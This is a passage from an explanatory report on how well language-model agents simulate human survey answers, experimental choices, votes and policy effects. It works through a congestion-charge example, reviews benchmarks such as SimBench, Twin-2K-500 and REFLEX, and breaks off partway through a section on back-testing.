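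The other comparisons are harder to interpret. A discussion differs from a count of answers in content as well as form, and people might follow a crowd less after talking to it. Only the friendship network came with real data showing that the new version was more realistic. Most of the repeated studies used older models such as GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues have shown that these results depended on the setup, so they can't be treated as general facts about people.

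### Matching the claim to the test

SILICA gives each finding a grade:

| Grade | What the finding needs | Findings with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Appears in at least one model in the standard setup | All except one |
| Robust | Keeps its direction in at least 80% of variations, in at least three model families, and altered payoffs do not reverse it | Groups agree on a name |
| Transferable | Also matches the human figure, and transcripts show a similar mechanism | None |

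Bin Tareaf published his margins and main outcomes before the first run but added the grades later. The middle grade requires only that an effect keep its direction. In the invented example, an effect that shrinks from 900 drivers to 150 keeps its direction, so a council would also need to set a limit on how much the size may change.

Ye and colleagues ask for the most thorough audits when a simulation informs policy, and lighter ones when it only suggests ideas for research. They acknowledge that no team can test everything, and advise starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim. The amount of computing required is a fair objection, since testing ten changes with four models, thirty seeds and two copies of the city takes 2,400 runs. An analyst could try each change on a smaller population first, though the social-network study shows that some effects appear only at larger sizes.

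### Stable and wrong

Flattening can make a false result look more robust than the true one. In the earlier example, the retired drivers' breaking points range from £0 to £20, while the flattened agents would all pay up to £10. Suppose that rewording the persona raises or lowers every breaking point by £1. In a simulation with the real spread, the share who give up driving at an £8 charge varies between 35% and 45%. In the flattened simulation, it is always zero, because every agent will still pay at least £9. At a charge of £9.50, however, the flattened result would jump between nobody and everybody giving up driving.

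Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues found something similar in their simulated social network. Agents based on an ordinary Qwen model began with complete agreement on two of three divisive questions and about 91% agreement on the third. Agents the team trained on real social media posts changed their opinions almost four times as often. The team varied the other settings at random, yet the change in agreement varied less than a third as much across runs with the ordinary agents as across runs with the trained ones. The team had no human data to show which society was more realistic, but the ordinary agents were stable largely because they disagreed so little to begin with.

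Testing several model families helps only if their errors differ, and the 37 models in the Lithuanian workplace survey commonly produced too little variety. If every model makes the retired drivers too alike, they can all predict that an £8 charge will have no effect.

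## Comparing the agents with real people

A simulation can produce the same wrong result with every layout and every model, so the analyst also needs data on people. There is no record of how drivers responded to a charge that doesn't exist yet, so she can only check whether similar agents have matched people on some other outcome, and judge how close that outcome is to driving into the centre.

Researchers have compared agents with people on five kinds of outcome:

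| What they compare | In the congestion example | How much evidence exists |
|---|---|---|
| Survey averages | Average support for the charge | The most, from dozens of studies |
| Answers within a group | How support varies among low-paid drivers | Several large benchmarks |
| One person's answers | Whether this particular porter supports it | Mainly two groups of Americans |
| Choices in experiments | Whether he would pay £8 in a laboratory game | A few dozen tasks, many of them famous |
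| Behaviour in the world | Whether he drives in on Monday | A few elections |

Most published accuracy figures belong in the first three rows, while the council's question belongs in the last.

### Survey averages

The optimistic case began with *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which introduced two terms. "Silicon sampling" means having a language model answer a survey as a series of described people, and "algorithmic fidelity" is how closely its answers reproduce the attitudes of many different groups. In the paper's best-known test, GPT-3 received short descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies from 2012 to 2020 and predicted how each had voted. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, reports in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* that GPT-3 was right about 90% of the time.

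*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) counts more than 1,300 citations of that paper. But the descriptions included party identification, which alone predicts most American votes. Verasight also points out that a test on past elections can't distinguish skill from memory. An early reply, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024), found that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

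Agents still do best on averages for familiar questions. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* summarizes the company's first study of simulated respondents, in which it gave GPT-4o-mini the demographics and party of 1,500 people it had surveyed. The simulated approval rating for Donald Trump was about four points off, slightly more than the difference expected from running another survey. Errors within subgroups reached 30 points, but errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the total.

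Agents' errors affect rankings even less. Suchecki and Florès cite a study of 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which simulated shoppers ranked the products about 90% as reliably as people reproduce their own rankings. If every agent overrates every product equally, the ranking doesn't change. So agents might help a council choose between three slogans for its charge, but a good ranking doesn't show how many drivers would pay.

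### Answers within a group

*SimBench*, the benchmark on which models were less accurate for specific groups, tests how well models predict the whole distribution of people's answers. It combines 20 data sets, from moral dilemmas to economic choices. A model scores 100 if it predicts exactly what share of people chose each option, and 0 if it does no better than assuming all options are equally popular. The best model in the original test scored 40.8.

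Assuming equal popularity is a low bar. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) sets higher ones. It measures error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match:

distance = ½ × Σ |*p* − *q*|

where *p* and *q* are the shares of people and agents who choose each option. On 400 combinations of group and opinion question, a specialised model and two recent Claude models all had a distance of about 0.06, so about 6% of answers were in the wrong place. On a separate set of questions held out of training, the specialised model's distance was 0.045. An ordinary statistical model based on demographics had 0.051, and the national figure alone had 0.056. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore came from the fact that European groups don't differ very much on these questions. The specialised model also got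 the direction of group differences right 84% of the time, against 77% for the statistical model.

These scores can make agents look more realistic than they are, because a model may be able to describe a distribution without being able to sample from it. In an example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model correctly estimated that 70% of a population would give one answer and 30% the other. But when the same model answered once for each simulated person, its answers did not follow those proportions. A simulated society needs accurate sampling because each agent makes its own choice.

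The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, tested simulated respondents against its own surveys. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. These agents were "digital twins", each built to represent one particular person, but the extra detail did not remove stereotype flattening.

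### One person's answers

In the earlier example of permanent random trip values, the population had the right spread, but individual agents had the wrong values. To rule this out, researchers have to compare each agent with the person it represents.

The interview-based agents described earlier come from the best-known study of this kind. The first version used GPT-4o, and the current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), reran the agents with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer had talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a personality test and several experiments, and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The team removed survey questions that overlapped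 with the interview.

People don't always repeat their own answers, so no agent could be expected to match them every time. The original study's 85% is a scaled figure that allows for this, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains:

scaled accuracy = share of answers the agent matches / share the person repeats two weeks later

In the new version, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. Dividing the average results by that figure gives the last column:

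| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% |
| Paragraph written by the person | 59.7% | 75% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

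Scaling gives a high score even to an agent that knows nothing about the person. A flat population, in which all 1,052 agents give the most common answer to every question, scores 75%. A fairer scale would start at 75%. On that scale, demographic personas cover only about 5% of the distance from the most common answer to the person's own consistency, while interviews and survey answers together cover about two-thirds. This improvement supports the earlier point that information from people is more useful than a story a model invents.

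A conventional machine-learning method, given demographics and other survey answers, matched 72.6% of responses. It had to learn from other participants' answers to each target question. The language model did not need those answers, which is a substantial advantage when the question is new, such as one about a planned charge.

The agents built from the most detailed data were also less flat. Their standard deviation was 87% of the human one, compared with 70% for agents built from demographics alone. But Park and colleagues warn that good predictions for individuals don't guarantee a realistic population. The agents didn't fully match people on any of the study's measures of distortion.

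The other main test gave a much less favourable result. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions each on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects, which took an average of 2.4 hours. Digital twins built from these answers at first scored 88% on the scaled measure. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article.

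To score accuracy, the team divided the average error by the width of the answer scale and subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, an agent that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83.

| Agents based on GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
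| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Using the 500 answers made no significant difference to accuracy compared with using 14 demographic facts. It did make the twins somewhat better at ranking people, but their correlation with the real answers was still weak, at 0.20. With the correction method described earlier, agents with that correlation would make a survey of 500 drivers as precise as one of 521. The twins' averages were typically off by 0.35 human standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking about ten people.

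Peng's team found a lower correlation than the original interview study partly because they measured something different. The interview study correlated answers across questions for each person, so an agent could do well by predicting that most people like free buses and dislike new taxes. Peng's team correlated answers across people for each question, which required an agent to predict who likes free buses more than others do, and an exemption policy depends on that kind of prediction.

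The difference in questions probably matters too. The General Social Survey asks about attitudes, and the interviews covered many of the same themes. In their interviews, participants directly answered about one in ten of the scored questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. The questions in the new studies of the digital twins were further removed from what the model had been told. The difference between models explains less, at least up to late 2025. When Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied the temperature and training method, the highest correlation was 0.23. Nobody has yet run the newest models on both sets of people under the same conditions.

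The direction of the twins' errors is also a problem for a council. They were more favourable than their human counterparts to government regulation of fees and surcharges, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare. Agents with the same leanings could make many public policies look more popular than they are. The twins also matched people with higher incomes and more education more closely, but the congestion charge would probably be hardest on people with less money. In the newer interview study, the accuracy of the most detailed agents varied by income and education no more than people's own consistency did, so the uneven accuracy may be easier to fix.

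### Choices in experiments

A driver who says £8 is outrageous may still pay it. Experiments with real money come closer to behaviour, and here the interviews stopped helping. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which one player decides how much money to share. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the prediction | Average error |
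|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Average choice, for everyone | 0.28 |
| Demographic persona | 0.27 |
| Model trained on other people's choices, interviews and surveys | 0.24 |
| The same person two weeks later | 0.21 |

Agents built from two-hour interviews made predictions no better than the sample average. Park's team attributes this to hyper-rationality, the agents' tendency to choose whatever earns the most. They suggest that people describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a longer interview wouldn't help much, but records of past behaviour might. In the congestion example, a record of the porter's journeys over a year could be more useful than his life story.

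The trained model's lower error is misleading, because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. An analyst who compares simulated populations only by their average individual error can end up choosing the flatter one. Among the retired drivers whose breaking points are spread evenly between £0 and £20, agents that all have a breaking point of £10 are off by £5 on average. Agents with exactly the right spread, but matched to those drivers at random, are off by £6.67.

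Experiments can also test whether groups of agents show the same general patterns of behaviour as people. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 published experiments and tested 45 hypotheses that later research on people had supported. One was that people offer more money when the other player can reject the offer. They ran ten models with four designs each, from no persona to a full life story. Their main score, which estimates how often the agents and the human study would lead to the same conclusion, ranged from 0.36 to 0.59.

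More detailed personas helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Giving Gemini 3 Flash life stories instead of no persona raised its score on individual reasoning from 0.50 to 0.67 but lowered its score on strategic games from 0.51 to 0.20. Choosing a driving route involves both, since the best route depends on what other drivers do. So an analyst can't assume that the design that did best on one kind of task will suit her simulation.

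### Behaviour in the world

Laboratory games last minutes, and participants know that someone is watching. In daily life, people also have habits, have to collect their children, and copy their neighbours. Few researchers have compared agents' behaviour with what people later did outside the laboratory, and most of those comparisons concern votes.

The cleanest test so far is Verasight's forecast of 14 competitive US Senate elections in November 2026. The company created 1,000 personas per state, calibrated to the 2024 election and recent party identification figures, and used GPT-6-sol, a leading OpenAI model, to estimate how each would vote. It froze the forecasts five weeks before election day, so the model could not have seen the results.

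| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls were slightly better. Without the average lean, the root-mean-square error would be about 6.0 points for the agents and 5.1 for the polls (the square root of the squared error minus the squared lean). Fourteen races are too few to draw much from that difference, the vote counts were preliminary, and the company has a commercial interest in the outcome.

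The simulated voters usually got the direction of demographic differences right but made them too small, the opposite of what Pew found with survey questions. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Party is a poor guide to these voters, and they may be the ones a campaign can persuade. Drivers who are undecided about an £8 charge might be similarly hard to simulate.

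Elections are also an unusually easy case, because newspapers report on them constantly, the choice is usually between two candidates, and previous results exist for every district. None of this holds for the first month of a new charge. A forecast of votes doesn't test how the personas interact, because they answered separately.

### The accuracy that Simile and Aaru report

Simile's advertised accuracy of 85–99% is the company's own figure, and a percentage of this kind is hard to interpret without knowing the outcome, the scale and a baseline. A population of identical agents would reach 75% on the scaled measure above. If Simile's lower figure measures the same thing as the 85% in the original interview study, it shows how well agents match individual survey answers, but not whether they can predict purchases, medicine-taking or responses to a policy.

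Simile's founders also led that study. Park and colleagues disclose that three of them co-founded the company and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They state that nobody has used the interviews, or the agents built from them, commercially. The study therefore provides evidence for a method but does not test Simile's product. Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders could not properly check the first version without the data. Academic researchers can now apply for the survey answers and the agents' responses, but not the interviews. Gallup's validation of Simile's agents would test the product more directly, but Gallup is also Simile's partner.

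Aaru instead promises a distribution of responses across a population, so individual accuracy matters less than the test in the second row of the first table, repeated for each group a client cares about. In its most public test, the 2024 presidential election, its simulated voters narrowly favoured Kamala Harris, but Donald Trump won. That miss is weak evidence against the method, since many conventional polls also showed a near tie. Whether right or wrong, a prediction of the winner of a single close race reveals very little about whether the simulated voters varied as real ones do.

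### Will larger models close the gap?

If agents fall short only because today's models are too small, a council could wait for larger ones. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models do better on three tasks: predicting how demographic groups answered the World Values Survey, what people chose in psychology experiments, and how participants in a long-running American study would answer in 2019, given their answers since 1986.

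They first compared 85 small models that differed only in size and training. Error fell steadily with the computing power used in training, following

log(error) = *α* + *β* log(computing power)

where *β* is negative, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by the same proportion. The formula explained 85–97% of the differences between models. The team then used 35 larger open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate what these gains would mean in practice.

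The outlook is good for populations that are well represented in training text. A model's general ability explained 60% of the variation in how well it simulated Canadians but only 6% for Pakistanis, and the pattern across countries followed how often their cities appeared in training text. Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 83 times as much computing power could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. This looks too optimistic because it extends a straight line down to zero, while under their own formula the error shrinks only by a proportion. With the same slope, 83 times the computing power would reduce the error by about two-thirds.

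Predictions of people's later lives improved more slowly. The best model was right 65% of the time, and another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power. About a third of the psychology tasks showed no reliable prospect of improvement. Larger models did not become better at reproducing human risk aversion, and additional training on human choices didn't change that for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. This could matter for a traffic simulation, because a commuter who chooses between a drive of 20 to 50 minutes and a train that always takes 40 is making a decision about risk.

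Other evidence on model size is mixed. Ziems's team notes that across the 45 models in *SimBench*, gains were steady among smaller models and diminished among larger ones. Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 noticeably narrowed the spread of answers when given demographic personas, while the older GPT-4o hardly narrowed it.

Ziems's team tested only base models because post-training reduces variety, but most builders use post-trained models. All three tasks were multiple-choice. The team expects simulating people in countries such as Canada and China to become cheaper and more reliable than surveying them. Even if that proves right, it would apply only to surveys, because each simulated person answered alone, without having to respond to other agents.

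## Comparing simulated policy effects with measured ones

In the earlier robustness example, a new persona layout could change ordinary traffic without changing the charge's effect, or the reverse. Errors relative to real people work the same way, because an error that is equally large with and without the policy cancels out:

error in the effect = error with the policy − error without it

Before the charge begins, the council can check only the error without it.

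Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that choosing the models, prompts or populations that reproduced individual survey answers with the smallest errors did not consistently reduce the error in the estimated effect. The design of the simulated world can also cause errors. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that many policies work by changing incentives, constraints or what people see. If the simulated world consists only of agents exchanging messages, the builder has to describe the policy in the prompt instead, and the simulation may then miss a real effect or produce one that doesn't exist.

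### Thirty classic experiments

The most direct test so far is REFLEX, a benchmark introduced in *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026). It rebuilds 30 experiments in which researchers changed one social condition and measured how people responded. In one, players in a public-goods game could punish each other. In another, researchers changed who was connected to whom in a network.

Most of the simulations have 4 to 16 agents, who act over several rounds. Their profiles come from 2,185 real people's answers about personality, age and education. The same agents take part with and without the change, see only what a participant in their position would see, and are not told which study they are in. Ordinary software calculates the consequences of their actions. The team ran every experiment with eight current models and five samples of agents per model.

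They also asked each model directly, from a description of the experiment, which way the effect would go. Both methods received the same kind of score:

score = share of results in the right direction − share in the reversed direction

A method that is always right scores 1, and one that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. GLM-5.3, the best of the eight models, scored 0.453, with 66.0% of simulations showing an effect in the right direction, 20.7% in the reverse direction and the rest no effect.

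| Model | Score when asked directly | Score when agents acted it out | Simulations that reversed the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.847 | 0.453 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.800 | 0.293 | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.753 | 0.287 | 29% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.713 | 0.200 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.707 | 0.260 | 29% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.680 | 0.307 | 30% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.647 | 0.260 | 27% |
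| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.533 | 0.140 | 35% |

Every model did better when asked directly. The scores also don't measure the size of the effect, so a simulation that got the direction right could still get the size badly wrong.

The direct answers are less impressive than they look because the experiments are famous, and the models' training data probably includes descriptions of many of them. The treatment also raised the outcome in 27 of the 30 experiments, so always predicting an increase would score 27/30 − 3/30 = 0.80. Only GLM-5.3's direct answers scored higher, and all eight sets of simulations scored far lower.

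Zheng's team tested whether the simulated worlds could produce the right answers at all. They had GLM-5.3 write fixed decision rules for the agents, then reran the experiments with those rules making the choices instead of a language model. The rules scored 0.853 and on average produced the right direction in all 30 experiments, so the simulated worlds did allow the right answers. But GLM-5.3 wrote the rules with full knowledge of how the software worked, and perhaps of the published results too, so this doesn't show that written rules would predict an unknown effect.

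When GLM-5.3's agents were given the model's own prediction of the result, the score rose only from 0.453 to 0.520, which could be chance. Doubling the number of agents had the same result. But rewording the instruction that sets up the agents' role produced scores from 0.220 to 0.593, a wider spread than that between the best and worst models.

The human results are also uncertain, because REFLEX takes the direction of each effect from a single published study. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project that retested findings from 164 studies in the social and behavioural sciences. About half replicated, often with weaker effects, so some simulations that REFLEX marks as wrong may be closer to the truth than the studies they contradict.

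### How accurate agents can produce the wrong effect

Zheng and colleagues use the term "bias cascade" for small differences between agents and people that accumulate on the way from the policy to the outcome. They prove with two tiny examples that this can happen even when the agents pass strict checks.

In one example, a policy raises the chance that a person thinks cooperation is worthwhile from 25% to 75%, and it does the same for the simulated agents. People cooperate exactly when they think it is worthwhile, so their cooperation rises by 50 percentage points. The agents cooperate whatever they believe, as models trained to be agreeable might, so the simulated effect is zero. An analyst who interviewed the agents about their beliefs would not detect the error.

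In the other example, each agent's choices are right too. Two friends each toss a coin on Monday to choose between the North café and the South café. On Tuesday, the first friend returns to their Monday café. Without the policy, the second friend also returns to their own Monday café. Under the policy, someone tells the second friend where the first one went. If the second friend is a real person, they then go to that café, but an agent goes to the other one.

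| Monday's choices (first friend, second friend) | Meet on Tuesday without the policy | Meet with the policy, people | Meet with the policy, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, North | Yes | Yes | No |
| North, South | No | Yes | No |
| South, North | No | Yes | No |
| South, South | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of pairs who meet | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The policy raises the rate of meetings by 50 percentage points among people and lowers it by 50 percentage points among agents. But every friend, real or simulated, visits each café half the time with or without the policy, so comparing how often individuals choose each café would show a perfect match between people and agents.

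Something similar happened in a REFLEX experiment that tested whether a comment that starts with an upvote attracts more of them, as it does among people. Twelve agents voted in turn on a comment asking for longer library hours during exams. All twelve upvoted it whether its score started at −1, 0 or +1, although the model had correctly predicted the human result when asked. When homogenization is this extreme, a simulated policy can't make a behavior more common because every agent already does it.

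Another experiment compares how a new behaviour spreads through a clustered network and a random one. Among people, it spreads further in the clustered network, where a person's contacts know each other and several of them can recommend the same thing. In one simulated run, half the agents in each network who heard about the behaviour adopted it. But in the clustered network, the agents who linked one cluster to the next rejected it, so only 8 of the 14 possible adopters heard about it, compared with all 14 in the random network. Final adoption was 29% in the clustered network and 50% in the random one, the reverse of the human result. Of five such runs, three reversed the human result, one showed no difference between the networks and one matched it.

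Zheng's team graded each experiment by the number of steps between the change and the outcome. Their published scores average about 0.5 for the four experiments with the fewest steps and 0.1 for the eight with the most. By subject, markets and reputation scored 0.53, while networks and communication scored 0.01. One exception to the pattern is the upvoting experiment, which has very few steps but scored zero. The grading also relied on judgment, and experiments with more steps differ in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that simulations would predict the effects of a congestion charge poorly, because the charge changes the traffic, which changes the next morning's choices, and this repeats for weeks.

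REFLEX doesn't show how much of the failure comes from flattening. Drawing a new sample of personas made no detectable difference to the results, as one would expect if the personas barely affected the agents' actions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that too little variety in those actions may have contributed to the failure, but they did not test this.

An effect that one simulation reproduces correctly may not appear in another. Letting players punish each other raised contributions with all eight models in REFLEX, as it does among people, but lowered them with four of the nine smaller models in Bin Tareaf's benchmark.

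### Predicting experiments in which people answer alone

Models do much better on survey experiments, in which people read something and then answer questions without interacting. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) collected 70 such experiments on almost 120,000 Americans, with 469 measured effects. GPT-4 answered as a described participant, with and without each message, and the differences between its answers correlated strongly with the real effects. The correlation remained high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain it. The predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Both GPT-4's predictions and experts' forecasts were less accurate for a separate collection of very large experiments that each tested many treatments.

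The predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones, as Bickley, an economist, points out in a commentary on the study. A correlation can't reveal this, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. As with the product rankings, a council could use such predictions to choose between leaflets, but not to estimate how many people the best one would persuade.

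In the first version of *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) also found inflated effects when they replaced the participants in 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. They report that it reproduced 76% of the main effects but may have produced false positives. A later version covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.

Flattening could explain part of this inflation. Psychologists usually divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers:

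standardised effect = difference between the averages / standard deviation

Suppose a message raises support by 0.2 points on a five-point scale among both people and simulated agents. If the standard deviation is 1 for people's answers and 0.5 for the agents' answers, the standardised effect is 0.2 for people and 0.4 for agents. Low variation also makes tiny differences statistically significant, which would produce false positives. An analyst should therefore compare effects in their original units, such as number of cars or percentage points.

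GPT-4 did worst on interaction effects, reproducing only 47% of those in the same experiments. An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a charge deters lower-paid drivers more than higher-paid ones. The exemption question is also about an interaction, although many of the interactions in psychology experiments involve two features of the situation rather than two groups of people.

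There is less evidence on accuracy by subgroup. According to Bickley, GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were broadly accurate across demographic groups, though somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. This doesn't show that a model can predict which group will respond more, because if a message affects everyone equally, a model that ignores group membership will look accurate for every group.

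Field experiments are closer to policy because they measure behaviour in everyday settings. In a project described in *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes of 319 published field experiments and was right about 78% of the time. It was less accurate on studies about gender and on those conducted outside Western countries. Because the experiments were already published, some of that accuracy may come from results in GPT-4's training data.

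*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated participants with real ones in three foreign-policy experiments, some of which involved group decisions. The simulated effects had the right direction but sometimes the wrong size. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to find treatments worth testing on real groups. Three experiments on one subject can't outweigh the 30 in REFLEX, but they suggest that interaction doesn't always ruin a prediction.

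### What policy simulations have been compared with

These experiments test models on known results. Simulations built specifically to study policies have usually faced easier tests.

VacSim, by Hou and colleagues (2025), simulates vaccine hesitancy. It gives 100 agents demographics from census data, connects them in a social network and exposes them to news about a disease and to measures meant to encourage vaccination. Before introducing the measures, the team adjusted the agents' attitudes to match real ones. They also checked whether the agents' answers fitted their profiles, and some did not. Neither step compares the simulated effect of a measure with the effect of a real vaccination campaign, and the team does not offer the results as definitive policy guidance.

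AgentSociety introduced a universal basic income in a simulated city of more than 10,000 agents, who then spent more and became less depressed. It reports that this agrees with real experiments in which people received regular cash payments. The comparison is weak because it mainly concerns the direction of the effects, and almost anyone would predict that people with more money spend more. A basic income paid to everyone could also change prices and wages, whereas an experiment pays a small sample and leaves the rest of the economy as it was.

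Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network that reproduced three problems of real ones: partisan echo chambers, a small elite that gets most of the attention, and the amplification of extreme voices. They then tested six changes, from a chronological feed to algorithms that favour posts with appeal across political divides. Most brought modest improvements, and some made things worse. Reproducing the problems supports the simulation's starting point, but it doesn't show that the changes would have the same effects on a real platform. Törnberg's later study with Michailidis and Santos found that a few partisan sentences in the personas caused much of the division on a similar platform. If the agents avoid opponents because of their personas, a new feed may fail in the simulation for a reason that wouldn't apply to people.

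Researchers have tested at least one of the six changes, a chronological feed, on real users. During the 2020 US election, a team working with Meta gave it to thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for three months and detected no change in their political polarization. But everyone else kept the usual feed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a whole platform switched.

More recent work uses better data but still does not compare simulated policy effects with measured ones. *POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) simulates how public anger spreads on the Chinese platform Weibo and compares the results with records of three real events. It then tests possible responses in the simulation and finds that empathetic messages, meant to calm people down, can deepen negative feeling. The paper presents this "empathy paradox" as a guide for strategy. The match with Weibo's records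 is evidence that the simulation can reproduce an outburst of anger, but the paradox is still a prediction that would have to be tested on people.

AgentSociety is the only one of these four simulations whose developers compared a simulated policy effect with a measured one, and that comparison could hardly have failed. This fits the findings of a separate 2025 review of the field by Larooij and Törnberg. According to *Testing, not presuming, adequacy* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the review concluded that researchers mostly adjust prompts until the output looks plausible, and that when they compare a simulated network with a real one, they describe the similarities without measuring how uncertain the match is. Li and Tao add that studies often present a few selected transcripts, with little information on how much the results vary between runs and few comparisons with simpler methods.

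Shao's team applied a stricter test to a simulation of buyers in a real market for second-hand luxury goods. A language model wrote the preferences of each type of buyer once, and ordinary software then simulated the purchases. The team adjusted the software to fit the sales records, but no permitted setting could reproduce the real market in any of its four segments, most often because the simulated buyers chose goods in the wrong price range. A repair reduced the error but did not remove it. Using a set of statistics kept out of both the fitting and the repair, the team also found that the simulation was wrong about how much buyers differ in the number of brands they buy, an error that every earlier check had missed.

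### A back-test for the congestion charge

A back-test applies the simulation to policies whose effects researchers have already measured, without letting the model or the analyst use the measured results. The council's analyst could test the simulation on other cities' road charges, parking fees and bus fares.

She needs policies that researchers evaluated after the model's training data ended. Ideally, the policies also began after that date, because newspapers may report emptier streets long before anyone publishes an evaluation. The agents must not be able to search the web. She should also write down a rule for choosing policies and include all that qualify, so that she can't leave out those with inconvenient results. For example, the rule could cover every new charge with a published evaluation and a comparison group. Very few policies will qualify with the newest model. More will qualify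 with an older model, but then she is testing a different model from the one she plans to use.

A researcher should register the model, personas, prompts, outcome, groups and predictions before looking at any results. Researchers already register human forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where forecasters can later compare their predictions with the results. She should also save all the output because companies can change or withdraw their models without warning, as Bickley notes.

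A simulation must be able to show an effect if the policy has one. Before testing any change, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, fix the simulated world and make sure the outcome can rise or fall. One REFLEX experiment, which lacked this room, tests whether people take less from a shared resource when others can see how much each person takes. The agents used up nearly all of the resource within two rounds in both conditions, which left little room for visibility to make a difference. Liu and colleagues stress that such preparations help researchers screen explanations but don't replace a comparison with people.

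Once the predictions are on record, the analyst compares effects for the whole population and for each group. Here are invented results for one city, in percentage points with 95% margins of error, where the two pay groups are equally large:

| | Measured effect | Simulated effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | −6 ± 2.1 | −6 ± 0.7 | 0 ± 2.2 |
| Lower-paid | −9 ± 3 | −12 ± 1 | −3 ± 3.2 |
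| Higher-paid | −3 ± 3 | 0 ± 1 | +3 ± 3.2 |
| Lower-paid minus higher-paid | −6 ± 4.2 | −12 ± 1.4 | −6 ± 4.5 |

The margin for each difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. The simulated overall effect matches the measured one exactly, and the error within each pay group is small enough that it could be due to chance. The stereotyping shows in the last row, where the simulated gap between the groups is twice the measured gap, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. An analyst advising on exemptions therefore has to test the gap itself.

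The simulated margins in the table reflect only the variation between runs. They should also include the variation across reasonable alternatives in a robustness audit like the one Ye and colleagues propose, which would make them wider. Wide margins make the test easy to pass, since a measured effect of −6 ± 10 is compatible with almost any prediction. The analyst should therefore apply the rule from Bin Tareaf's benchmark and pass a prediction only if the whole range of the difference between the simulated and measured effects falls within a preset limit.

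The simulation also has to beat cheaper methods. One is to ask the same model directly how much the charge will reduce traffic. This can work well: Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-4 to forecast the effects in a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, against 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Another cheap method is a simple statistical forecast, such as the average effect of earlier charges, adjusted for their price. The comparison fits in one line:

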